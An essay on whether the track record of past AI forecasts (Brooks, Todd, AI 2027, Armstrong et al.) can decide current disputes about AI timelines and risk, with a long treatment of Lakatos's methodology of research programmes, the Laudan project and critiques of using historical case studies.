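# Whether past AI forecasts can decide between present claims about AI timelines and risk

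## What it means for a record of forecasts to decide a dispute

Since the 1950s, people have forecast human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that match humans at most tasks. Many of the dates they named have passed. Sceptics and believers in rapid AI progress both cite the results but draw opposite conclusions.

Sceptics argue that people have always overhyped AI, so listeners should discount today's claims. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former AI chief at Meta, recalls "a long history" of researchers being too optimistic about when machines will overtake humans, and he expects human-level AI to take "quite a while" yet (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). He also has technical reasons, and he tells people not to listen to the chief executives of AI companies, who have products to sell. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts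 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had already encountered the general argument that repeated over-hype in the past makes over-optimism likely now.

Believers answer with more recent forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone, Todd included, had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders, whom LeCun wants everyone to ignore, mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd judged that a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

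The two histories are compatible, since researchers may well have been far too hopeful in 1960 and forecasters too cautious in 2025. The dispute is about what either period is evidence for.

### Forecasts and the theories behind them

A forecast here means a statement about the future that some possible outcome would count against. "AI will change everything" is not yet a forecast, because nobody has said what outcome would count against it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) use much the same test in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. For them, a prediction constrains expectations, meaning that someone who believes it expects to see different things from someone who does not.

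Most of the argument concerns two kinds of claims. A timeline claim is about when AI will reach some level of ability, such as matching humans at most tasks. A risk claim is about how likely advanced AI is to cause great harm, up to human extinction. People can agree on one and disagree on the other. Someone may expect human-level AI within five years and think it will be safe, or expect it to take a century and still fear that it will cause great harm.

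Many forecasts rest on a doctrine, a general theory about how AI works or develops. One example is the belief that known methods will reach human level once they have enough computing power. To get a date from that belief, a forecaster has to add premises about how much computing power is enough and how fast it will get cheaper.

A track record is the set of a person's, group's or doctrine's past forecasts whose outcomes are known. It excludes forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived, however plausible or silly they look.

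### Which predictions anyone can score

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types, some of which are much easier to disprove with evidence than others.

Timeline and outcome predictions attach a date to a milestone. One example is the prediction, taken from Alan Turing, that by 2000 a machine would pass the Turing test, that is, converse in writing well enough to pass for human. In principle, scoring such a prediction only requires checking on the date whether the milestone has been reached, but by then it may be less clear what counts as reaching it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. Each says that something will happen by a given year, no earlier than a given year, or not in his lifetime, by which he means not before 2050. He has reviewed the list every year since, marking dates as accurate, too optimistic or too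 pessimistic. Even with such plain rules, he had to add a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but not as promised, as he describes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. His main example is driverless taxis. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but people still intervene remotely when a car has trouble.

A scenario is a conditional claim, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Employment figures cannot count for or against that claim until someone has built such a system. In everyday use, "scenario" has a looser meaning that can mislead here. *AI 2027*, a well-known story of a rapid AI takeoff, is presented as a scenario but contains many dated numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could grade it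 like any dated forecast. They put real progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

A plan is a claim that a certain course of action would succeed. One example is the plan to build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. A plan is tested only when somebody tries it, so if nobody has tried this one, the absence of simulated brains isn't evidence against it. The best-known plan that people did try is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. It launched AI as a field, and Armstrong and colleagues read it as badly wrong about how difficult the work would be.

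The last type, which Armstrong and colleagues call issues and metastatements, covers general claims about the field, such as that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology (the theory of knowledge), or that AI systems of almost any design will tend towards certain dangerous behaviours. A single working machine would refute a claim that AI is impossible, but no number of failed machines would prove it. Many other claims of this type must be reworked before they predict anything observable. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a formula that in effect states that it cannot be proved. As it stands, this argument puts no limit on what a machine might be observed to do, so Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that self-reference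 will be a problem for advanced AIs. That prediction is testable, but Lucas might reject it, and its failure would count more against the intuition behind his argument than against the argument itself.

So only some published AI predictions can be scored. Armstrong and colleagues drew on a database of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, and only 95 of them gave a timeline for the development of AI. Risk claims are harder to score than timeline claims because they tend to be conditional or general. A record made up mostly of dated milestones is at most indirect evidence about risk claims.

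### How much a result should count

Once a forecast has come true or failed, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that outcome under one view divided by its probability under a rival view.

In an invented example, a believer and a sceptic forecast in January whether an AI system will pass a certain law school's final examinations by December. The believer gives it 60% and the sceptic 20%. If a system passes, the ratio of the believer's probability to the sceptic's is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the evidence favours the believer three to one. If none passes, the relevant probabilities are the believer's 40% and the sceptic's 80%. The ratio is then 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which favours the sceptic two to one.

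An onlooker then multiplies:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

After a pass, someone who began at even odds between the two views moves to three to one, or a 75% probability that the believer's view is right. Someone who began with a 10% probability for the believer's view (odds of one to nine) moves to three to nine, or 25%. Both have treated the evidence correctly, and they still disagree. A record can settle their dispute only if it contains enough such results to outweigh the difference in their starting odds.

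Five results that each favor one view by three to one together favor it by 243 to one, but only if the results are independent given each view. If all five depended on the same fall in chip prices, they provide little more evidence than a single result. A forecast to which both parties gave a 90% probability does not favor either of them, even if it comes true and one of them later cites it as a success.

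The sceptics' opening argument, that past forecasts were wrong, seems to bear only indirectly on when human-level AI will arrive. Everyone who predicted it for 1980 was wrong, whether it arrives in 2030 or in 2080. Those misses are about as probable in either case, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one, and the misses alone barely help to tell which date is right. Any force they have must come from what they suggest about the people now making forecasts. On that argument, researchers have tended to name dates too early and today's researchers probably share the habit, so their dates deserve less weight.

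Another problem is that survival is only weak evidence against a small probability of catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) lists a century of failed prophecies of doom and complains that people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade have protected themselves, because if everyone is still here in ten years, they can say they were 90% right. The complaint is justified. If a rival puts the chance at 0.1%, the probability of surviving the decade is 0.9 under the first forecast and 0.999 under the second. The ratio is about 0.9, so survival would lower the odds of the first forecast relative to the second by about a tenth.

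### Forecaster, method, doctrine

A missed date can count against the forecaster, their method, or the theory of AI they relied on. Arguments from history often fail to keep these separate.

The most familiar use of a record of forecasts is to judge the forecaster, though a person can be reliable on one kind of question and poor on another. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, compares two of Musk's statements. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus complains that the date moved two years and Musk's confidence did not fall, which is fair enough, although the two milestones are not quite the same. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his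 own seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Yet Todd recalls a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about AI's coming progress in mathematics. Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy", but that progress came.

A method is a way of producing forecasts, and different people can use the same one. Armstrong and colleagues list causal models, extrapolation of past trends, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, and expert or non-expert judgement. To test a method, one pools the forecasts of everyone who used it. Armstrong and colleagues did this for expert judgement about when AI would arrive, and found no evidence that the experts' dates differed from other people's. This is evidence against expert judgement as a way of dating AI's arrival, but it doesn't show whether any particular expert understands AI.

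Doctrines are harder to test with forecasts, because a forecast can fail without refuting the theory behind it. For example, in March 2025 Todd held that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on large bodies of data, reinforcement learning (training by reward), extra computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. So far they have. Several of Todd's numbers were nevertheless much too low, for reasons that had little to do with the doctrine. He was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also hadn't fully allowed for the fact that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and kept the doctrine.

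Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* that in the 1990s he and many colleagues were sure that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. It arrived nearly thirty years later, through "a completely different technology". The forecasters were wrong about the date and, insofar as they expected the methods of the day to succeed, wrong about the methods too. They were right that people would one day simply talk to computers. Anyone who cites this episode has to say which of these beliefs it is meant to count for or against.

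### Two meanings of "historicism"

This report uses "the historicist view" to mean the idea that a field's history is evidence for or against theories about that field. Philosophers of science, including Imre Lakatos, have worked out this idea in detail. Karl Popper used "historicism" differently in *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he attacked the belief that history follows laws that let a thinker predict where society must go. *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959) quotes the book's dedication to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Someone who holds the historicist view can treat forty years of missed dates as evidence about a theory without supposing that any such law produced them.

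Popper's central argument is still relevant to forecasts of technology. Mises Wire gives it in three steps: the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history; nobody can predict that growth by rational methods; therefore nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which is usually defended on the grounds that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

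Popper limited his own argument. In his 1957 preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allows that one can test social theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He rules out predicting history only so far as new knowledge may shape it. His argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasts of the form "if someone builds this, that will follow", at least where the step from condition to result does not itself depend on new knowledge. It counts against a timeline claim only to the extent that human-level AI depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

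The parties disagree about how far reaching human-level AI depends on new ideas. Armstrong and colleagues distinguished grind, where hard work and resources reliably bring success, from insight, where someone must have a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that had gone unproved for more than a century when they wrote, and they asked how anyone would forecast when it would be proved. If reaching human-level AI mostly takes more chips and more data, Popper's argument hardly applies to forecasts of it. If it takes several insights as difficult as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, dated forecasts need very wide margins, whoever makes them.

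A forecaster who doesn't know what the next discovery will be may still have a fair idea of how often discoveries come. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that in 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gained that status in 2023. Brooks had no idea in 2018 that they would be it, and he says he was lucky with the year.

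## The view that a field's history can judge its doctrines

A doctrine can survive many failed forecasts, because its supporters can nearly always blame something else. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to use a doctrine's history as evidence against it. He took much from Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and that scientists should reject a theory once an observation has refuted it. Lakatos thought much of the best science had broken the second rule.

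Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives a toy example of why a failed prediction doesn't by itself refute a theory. A physicist believes that a thread breaks whenever it carries more than its strength allows. The physicist hangs a two-pound iron weight on a thread thought to hold only one pound, and it doesn't break. At least one of the physicist's beliefs must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which. A magnet may be hidden in the ceiling, damp may have strengthened the thread, the scales may be wrong, or an assistant may have misreported what happened. The physicist can keep the theory about threads for as long as they are willing to change one of their other beliefs instead.

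### Core and protective belt

Lakatos therefore assessed whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and supporters can change these assumptions.

In Newtonian astronomy, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), these laws alone imply nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky. To get a prediction, an astronomer has to add assumptions from the belt about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they are moving. If a planet isn't where the core and the belt together imply it will be, then the core or the belt contains something false, and supporters of the programme look for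 the fault in the belt.

A good programme also includes a plan for changing the belt, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. When a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian looks for another body whose gravity might be pulling it off course. Astronomers found Neptune this way, which strengthened Newton's programme.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

If supporters may always protect the core, it is hard to see how evidence could count against it. Lakatos's solution was to judge each change to the belt by what it adds. A change is worth something if the new version of the theory predicts facts that nobody expected and observers then confirm at least some of them. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it kept achieving this, though he did not demand a success at every step. He called it degenerating if its supporters only explained facts after others had found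 them, or if their new predictions kept failing or came from patches unrelated to the programme's plan.

One of his examples of progress was Edmond Halley's prediction that a comet would return. Halley observed part of its path, used Newton's theory to work out the rest, and was right. Another was Einstein's prediction that two stars would appear a different distance apart during a solar eclipse than at night. Nobody had thought to make that measurement before.

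Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. After each prediction failed, Marxists explained the failure, for instance by attributing workers' rising living standards to imperialism. Lakatos was not a neutral judge. He had been a committed communist in Hungary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later wanted a definition of science that would exclude Soviet Marxism.

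A degenerating programme can recover, so Lakatos thought it could be rational to keep working on one, even after a rival had overtaken it. What he ruled out was denying its poor record. The scores of rival programmes, he wrote, must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". (Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, objected that a standard with no time limit rules nothing out.)

A programme that Lakatos's own school had judged to be degenerating later recovered. In 1974 his follower Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, published a study of two programmes in research on intelligence. One explained differences between groups' IQ scores by environment and the other by heredity, and Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating by comparison. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity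 could not explain that, and the environmental programme took the lead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. This reversal suggests that a verdict of "degenerating" mainly describes a programme's past, and in this case it was a poor guide to the next thirteen years. It does not refute Lakatos's rules, which allow for such reversals.

### Testing theories of method against scientists' judgements

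Lakatos's rules are themselves a doctrine about how good science works, and other philosophers had proposed different ones. Lakatos (1970) argued in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* that history could help choose between them.

History records what scientists did, so it cannot obviously test a theory of method, which is about what they ought to do. Forrai, in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, illustrates the gap with genocide, which is evil even though it happens. Lakatos got around this difficulty by comparing a theory's judgements with those of scientists. Philosophers had never agreed on a general definition of good science, but he thought that for two centuries scientists had largely agreed about which particular achievements were good. So his first test was to reject any theory of method that conflicts with the shared judgements of leading scientists.

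Popper's theory fails this test. Popper wanted scientists to state in advance which observations would make them give up even their most basic assumptions, and he criticised psychoanalysts for not doing so. Lakatos pointed out that Newtonians could hardly have named such observations either. In 1859 astronomers discovered that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Most physicists put the problem aside or offered makeshift solutions. Schindler notes in *Beyond footnotes* that they kept the theory for another 56 years, until Einstein gave them a better one. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos concluded that refuting a theory and rejecting it are different things. Even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, he wrote, "only Einstein's theory made us reject it".

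Popper admired Newtonian physics, but under his rule some of the best physicists of the nineteenth century were dogmatists. Popper could reply that only the whole system, core and belt together, has to be open to refutation. Lakatos answered that good scientists routinely set aside the known anomalies that every large programme contains, so even this milder rule would make them dogmatists.

Two older theories of method did no better. Inductivists held that scientists derive their laws from observed facts. Their favourite example was Newton's law of gravitation, but Pierre Duhem had shown that Newton did not reach it that way. Conventionalists held that scientists replace clumsy systems with simpler ones, and their favourite example was the replacement of Ptolemy's system by Copernicus's. But Thomas Kuhn and other historians had found that Copernicus's system was at least as complicated as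 Ptolemy's.

The weak point of the test is the choice of leading scientists. Forrai argues that anyone who picks them by their achievements must already have rules for judging achievements, and those rules are what the test is supposed to examine. Picking them by citations or reputation avoids this problem but comes close to saying that whoever has the most influence is right. Scientists may also be poor judges of older work. Most think Copernicus's own system was better than Ptolemy's, but historians now doubt this.

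### Treating theories of method as research programmes

Lakatos gave up this test in the same paper. Schindler finds three reasons. The first, which he calls "almost hilarious", is that Lakatos's own theory would have failed the test too. Lakatos held that no experiment is decisive at the time, yet he admitted that at least some had an immediate impact, such as the experimental refutation of parity, the principle that the laws of physics do not distinguish left from right. More generally, he thought that any theory of method will clash with some human judgements, because no set of human judgements is completely rational. The second reason is that scientists who see such a clash may, on reflection, change their judgement and accept the general rule.

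The remaining reason seems the strongest. Lakatos had argued that one counterexample is not enough to reject a theory in physics, so he could not consistently reject a theory of method because of one.

His second test therefore treats theories of method as research programmes too. A philosopher should give up a theory of method only for a better one, which makes sense of more of scientists' judgements, including some that earlier theories gave no reason to expect. The better theory may also lead people to revise a judgement. By this standard, Popper had improved on the inductivists. They had dismissed refuted theories as superstition, including the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. On Popper's account, such a theory could be good science that turned out to be false.

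Lakatos claimed as a further improvement that his theory made it reasonable for Newtonians to be patient about Mercury, and for Niels Bohr to publish a model of the atom in 1913 that was inconsistent with the physics it was built on. He also predicted that where a single experiment is usually said to have defeated a theory, historians would find a long struggle between two programmes that began before the experiment and continued after it.

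Schindler objects that Lakatos left it vague what counts as a new success for a theory of method. The Newtonians' patience was already known, and Lakatos's account seems to Schindler "almost designed" to accommodate cases like it. That is uncomfortably close to the after-the-fact explanation that Lakatos criticized in science. Schindler thinks a simpler idea in the same paper is more promising, namely that we should prefer the theory of method that makes the most historical facts come out as rational. Some facts matter more than others, so people will still disagree about how to weight them, and Schindler doesn't expect any mechanical procedure to settle this.

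Simply counting rational episodes would also let a philosopher get a perfect score by declaring that everything scientists have ever done was rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry, since such a theory could never be used to criticise anyone. Lakatos tried to prevent it by letting philosophers overrule scientists when a field has gone bad, but he didn't specify when that would be. His approach also faces a charge of circularity, because he let each theory of method determine which part of history counts as rational ("internal") and which does not ("external").

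### The Laudan project

In the 1980s the philosopher Larry Laudan and several colleagues tried to do this kind of testing systematically. They complained that Kuhn, Lakatos and others who had built theories of scientific change on history mostly used it for illustration and had never tested those theories thoroughly. Laudan, Donovan and colleagues began with a 1986 paper, also published in Brazil as *Mudança científica*, in which they listed the empirical claims of Kuhn, Feyerabend, Lakatos and Laudan himself in nontechnical language, sorted by author and by topic.

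The project used plain language to make rival theories comparable. Kuhn wrote about paradigms and Lakatos about research programmes, so the project used the neutral term "guiding assumptions" for both. As Perry (2022) describes in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, the organisers broke the theories into separate theses and had them tested against case studies, much as a scientist tests a hypothesis by checking its consequences. They decided against surveying living scientists, partly because they considered people's memories unreliable.

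Donovan, Laudan and Laudan published the results in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988). Its nineteen contributors were historians, philosophers and scientists, and they took their cases from the physical sciences. The cases from the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries included Galileo's support for Copernicus, Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether, and the theory that whirling matter carries the planets around. Those from chemistry included the eighteenth-century chemical revolution, molecular geometry in nineteenth-century France, and August Kekulé's theory of benzene.

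The editors concluded that guiding assumptions exist and are important in the physical sciences. Two other claims seemed unfounded to them: that novel predictions are especially important, and that anomalies are insignificant. Both are close to the centre of Lakatos's theory, so it did badly in a large historical test of theories of method, the kind of test he had wanted.

This may not settle the question. Perry points out that only one author examined each episode, and that the restriction to physical science may have affected the conclusions. He also reports the philosopher Thomas Nickles's objection that the most useful methods nearly always depend on the context and subject matter. If so, a general thesis about science may fail because it is too general. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, found the basic idea appealing but doubted the value of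 testing so many specific theses from a "massive list" based on a few philosophers' writings. One reason for doubt, as the thread example suggests, is that when a thesis fails on its own, it may be unclear what this means for the theory it came from.

The organisers had also removed the normative side of the theses, because they wanted to know how science actually works. Their result on novel predictions therefore describes how scientists behaved and does not settle whether a successful prediction should count for more than an explanation made afterwards.

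### Prediction and explanation after the fact

The main argument for giving predictions extra weight is that someone who already knows a result can adjust a theory until it fits. The fit is then nearly guaranteed whether the core of the theory is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. This adjustment isn't possible when the prediction is made before the result is known, so a successful prediction is strong evidence if it was also unlikely on rival views.

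Lakatos's example is the phases of Venus, which are like the Moon's. Copernicans predicted them, but followers of Tycho Brahe, who believed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, explained them only by adjusting their theory afterwards. Lakatos thought this difference should count in the Copernicans' favour.

Lakatos named John Stuart Mill, John Maynard Keynes and Kuhn as opponents. The argument on their side is that only the logical relation between a theory and a fact matters, and that this relation is the same whichever came first. Suppose two astronomers independently arrive at the same theory, one before anyone has seen the phases of Venus and one after. It would be odd to say that the phases support the first astronomer's theory but not the second's. According to Lakatos, Kuhn regarded the Copernicans' success with Venus as propaganda rather than proof.

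Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a shift in Mercury's orbit, and scientists generally took this as important evidence for the theory. But astronomers had known about the shift for decades, so by Lakatos's original definition it was not a new fact and earned Einstein's programme no credit. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as new if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the core of the programme to explain it. Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems, and the explanation of Mercury's orbit was a by-product.

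Under the amendment, dates no longer matter in themselves, but the reason for distrusting explanations made afterwards remains. The amendment is harder to apply, because one has to find out how a theorist arrived at a theory and which facts it was meant to fit. This is much easier with a dated prediction, since nobody can fit a theory to a result that is not yet available.

### What the view requires of a field

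Judging doctrines by a field's history requires knowing what the doctrines were, preferably from statements made before the results came in. A historian who adds to a doctrine in hindsight can credit it with successes that its supporters never predicted. Lakatos himself was careless about this. He counted electron spin as part of Bohr's 1913 programme because it fitted naturally, though he conceded that Bohr may not have thought of it then. Schindler reports that Kuhn described the resulting history as "philosophy fabricating examples".

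The forecasts also have to follow from the doctrine and explicitly stated auxiliary assumptions. Halley's prediction depended on Newton's laws and on observations of the comet, so its success was evidence for those laws. If Halley had merely guessed that the comet would return, his success would have been little evidence for them.

Finally, this kind of judgement requires a record of the outcomes, including the failures. Lakatos judged programmes against their rivals, so the record must also include the rivals' forecasts about the same events.

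## The objection that choosing the cases already assumes a theory

Anyone who uses a field's history as evidence has to decide which episodes to include, where each one begins and ends, and what counts as a success. Someone who relies on a theory to make these decisions can hardly claim that the result is a fair test of that theory. Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. The past contains far more than anyone can use, so whoever appeals to it has to select some episodes and describe them.
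2. Nobody can do this without some view of what matters in the field's history.
3. That view comes from one of the theories under test.
4. Episodes that people select and describe with the help of a theory will fit it, whether or not it is true.
5. A fit that would appear whether or not a theory is true is no evidence for it.

Therefore a field's history cannot decide between theories about that field.

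Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, and premise 5 only restates the rule that a likelihood ratio of one favours neither theory. The dispute is about whether the selector's view has to come from a theory under test, and whether that view guarantees that the chosen cases fit the theory.

### Internal and external history

Some of the best support for premise 3 comes from philosophers who wanted to use history. Joseph Agassi, a student of Popper's, published *Towards an Historiography of Science* in 1963. According to Lakatos, Agassi tried to turn Popper's theory of method into a systematic way of writing history. He predicted that a historian would find a theory contradicted by each great experimental discovery. He applied this to discoveries by Galvani, Oersted, Priestley, Röntgen and Hertz. Most of these were considered lucky accidents, and Hertz at first thought his had confirmed a theory.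 Agassi held that all five had refuted a theory, and he claimed to have identified that theory in most cases. A historian who didn't share Popper's view would have had little reason to look for these refuted theories.

Lakatos agreed that historians need a theory of method, and wrote that the history of science without philosophy of science "is blind". Historians usually called the history of ideas "internal" and the history of social conditions "external". Lakatos redefined both terms. For him, internal history is whatever a given theory of method can explain as rational, and external history is everything else, which he left to psychology and sociology. The boundary therefore moves whenever a historian adopts a different theory.

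Inductivists used the example of Johannes Kepler, who concluded from Tycho Brahe's unusually precise observations that the planets move in ellipses. But they cannot explain as rational why astronomers collected those facts and not others, so they have to leave that to external history. Conventionalists, who emphasize simplicity, used the example of Copernicus, and Lakatos remarked that most accounts of the Copernican revolution took the conventionalist view. Conventionalists have trouble explaining why anyone tried a new system before its advantages were clear.

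Whether a scientist's mood counts as rational or as a matter of psychology can also depend on the theory of science used to judge it. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the radiation that hot bodies give off, and he was unhappy with it because it seemed arbitrary. A follower of Popper sees the formula as a bold, testable hypothesis and has to treat Planck's unhappiness as a matter of psychology. Lakatos thought Planck was right to be unhappy, because the formula was a patch with no connection to the plan of his research programme. In other cases Popper's followers, unlike Lakatos, could call it rational that scientists had immediately accepted an experiment as a refutation when no better theory was available.

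External history could become a place to put every episode that doesn't fit. Palmer (2000) raises the resulting worry about Lakatos in *Philosophy of Science and History of Science*. If people can write history only with the help of a philosophy of science, it is unclear how they could find out whether that philosophy agrees with the past.

### Prout and Bohr

Kuhn's complaint that Lakatos was making up his examples was partly about two episodes in physics and chemistry. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, contains Lakatos's account of both episodes and a reply by Kuhn.

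In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number, taking hydrogen as one. Lakatos writes in his main text that Prout knew very well that many measurements contradicted him and blamed impure samples. But he admits in a footnote that Prout actually denied there were any anomalies, and believed that the atomic weight of chlorine, which is about 35.5, was exactly 36.

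Lakatos wanted an example of scientists who knowingly put anomalies aside. Some later chemists did this, though Prout didn't. In 1860 Jean Stas gave up on Prout's idea because of his own careful measurements. Marignac replied that the measurements were excellent but that imperfect methods might still explain the differences. Twentieth-century scientists found that atoms of one element can have different weights and that chemical methods cannot separate them. Natural chlorine, for example, is a mixture of two such kinds. The episode therefore still supports Lakatos when told accurately, with Marignac in the role Lakatos gave to Prout. Schindler considers the distortion minor and thinks Lakatos would have helped his own case by putting the facts in the main text.

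Lakatos's account of the Bohr episode is harder to repair. He included electron spin in Bohr's plan of 1913, but concedes in another footnote that Bohr accepted it only in 1926. Lakatos warned readers to take some of his statements with "tons" of salt. Kuhn answered that historians also make mistakes, but would not include a factual report they knew to be false.

Lakatos and Kuhn also disagreed about what Bohr had been trying to do. In Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, electrons circle a nucleus, and according to the accepted theory of electromagnetism such an atom should collapse. Lakatos thought Bohr set out to solve this problem. Kuhn replied that most older models of the atom had the same difficulty, and that Bohr had begun with the much more routine task of improving the approximations in a paper by C. G. Darwin about the energy that charged particles lose as they pass through matter.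 In Kuhn's account, Bohr was surprised to find during this work that Rutherford's atom was mechanically unstable, and he stabilised it with a device like one of Planck's. He came across Balmer's formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum only later, while trying to reconcile his model with a rival one.

Kuhn's version is not neutral either. He believed that scientific revolutions grow out of routine puzzle-solving, he called Bohr an ideal case for his view, and he admitted that his narrative was a rational reconstruction like any other history. So Lakatos and Kuhn each used the same episode to support his own theory, much as premise 3 would lead one to expect. But they disagreed about what Bohr was calculating before he published, and a historian can look for evidence of that in his papers and letters. They also both accepted that Bohr did not know Balmer's formula when he began, which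 counts against the common inductivist account that Balmer drew a law from the data and Bohr then explained it.

Where the story ends also matters. Lakatos described the last years of Bohr's programme as increasingly sterile, then turned to a rival programme, wave mechanics, and called it a coincidence that it appeared just when Bohr's was in trouble. Kuhn objected that Lakatos had left out matrix mechanics, the first version of modern quantum mechanics, which physicists reached in those same years by working on the problems of Bohr's programme. This omission seems more serious than either of the footnotes because it changes the verdict on the programme.

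### Pitt's dilemma and Giere's gap

Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, argued that the problem extends well beyond Lakatos. If a philosopher chooses a case because it illustrates a thesis, the case does not clearly support the thesis, since critics can say that the philosopher made the history fit. Starting with the case and no thesis does not help, because it is unreasonable to generalise from one case "or even two or three". Pitt concluded that even very good case studies do nothing to support philosophical claims.

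He added that nobody has criteria for what counts as a case. To explain what Galileo did, a historian has to put him in some context, and Pitt lists sixteen possible ones, including the court of the Medici, the Counter-Reformation and Galileo's struggle to support his family. Concepts also change over time. "Scientific" was not a term in use when Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter. Today people count as observations the pictures of one of those moons that a space probe took and transmitted, which stretches the concept far beyond looking at something. A philosopher who uses Galileo to study scientific observation may just be reading a modern idea back into the past.

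Pitt conflates two faults that the blog post *Thinking through Historical Cases* separates. Selection bias is choosing episodes that suit one's view, and construction bias is describing an episode in a slanted way, however it was chosen. Lakatos's account of Prout is an example of construction bias. In *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz restate the first half of Pitt's dilemma as a worry about the possibility of selection bias. This wording is useful because a possible bias is a reason to check a set of cases, but not yet a reason to discard it.

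The other half of the dilemma assumes that the only use for cases is to count them up and generalise. Extinct's *Doing History & Philosophy of Science like Paleontology* (2017) argues that case studies also help philosophers develop their concepts and find out what these are good for. Burian's *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* (2001) gives up on universal claims about "the" scientific method and defends case studies that do not try to test any. Schindler adds that philosophers rarely make such claims. Those who think that many scientific explanations are causal, for example, don't claim that all are. These replies justify using case studies in philosophy, but they offer less to someone who wants to use a record to decide between two general doctrines. Doing so requires generalising, which takes many cases or a good reason to think that a few are typical.

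In 1973 Ronald Giere raised a separate difficulty, the gap between what scientists did and what they ought to do. Schindler reports that most philosophers now think they can avoid this problem. One way, which Giere himself later took, is to treat a theory of science as an empirical theory like any other. Another, from Laudan, is to read a rule of method as advice about how to reach a goal, so that historians can check whether people who followed the advice reached it. Schindler has doubts about Laudan's solution. But Giere's gap affects only theories about how people should reason. A doctrine about how some part of the world works makes no claim about what anyone ought to do, so its record of successes and failures can be direct evidence for or against it.

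### How far selection fixes the result

Contrary to premise 4, cases chosen with the help of a theory often don't fit that theory. Conventionalists chose Copernicus because they thought his system was simple, but it turned out not to be. Lakatos and Zahar also studied Copernicus, but Schindler points out that by Lakatos's own criteria, the Copernican programme was degenerating for about a hundred years before Galileo and Newton rescued it.

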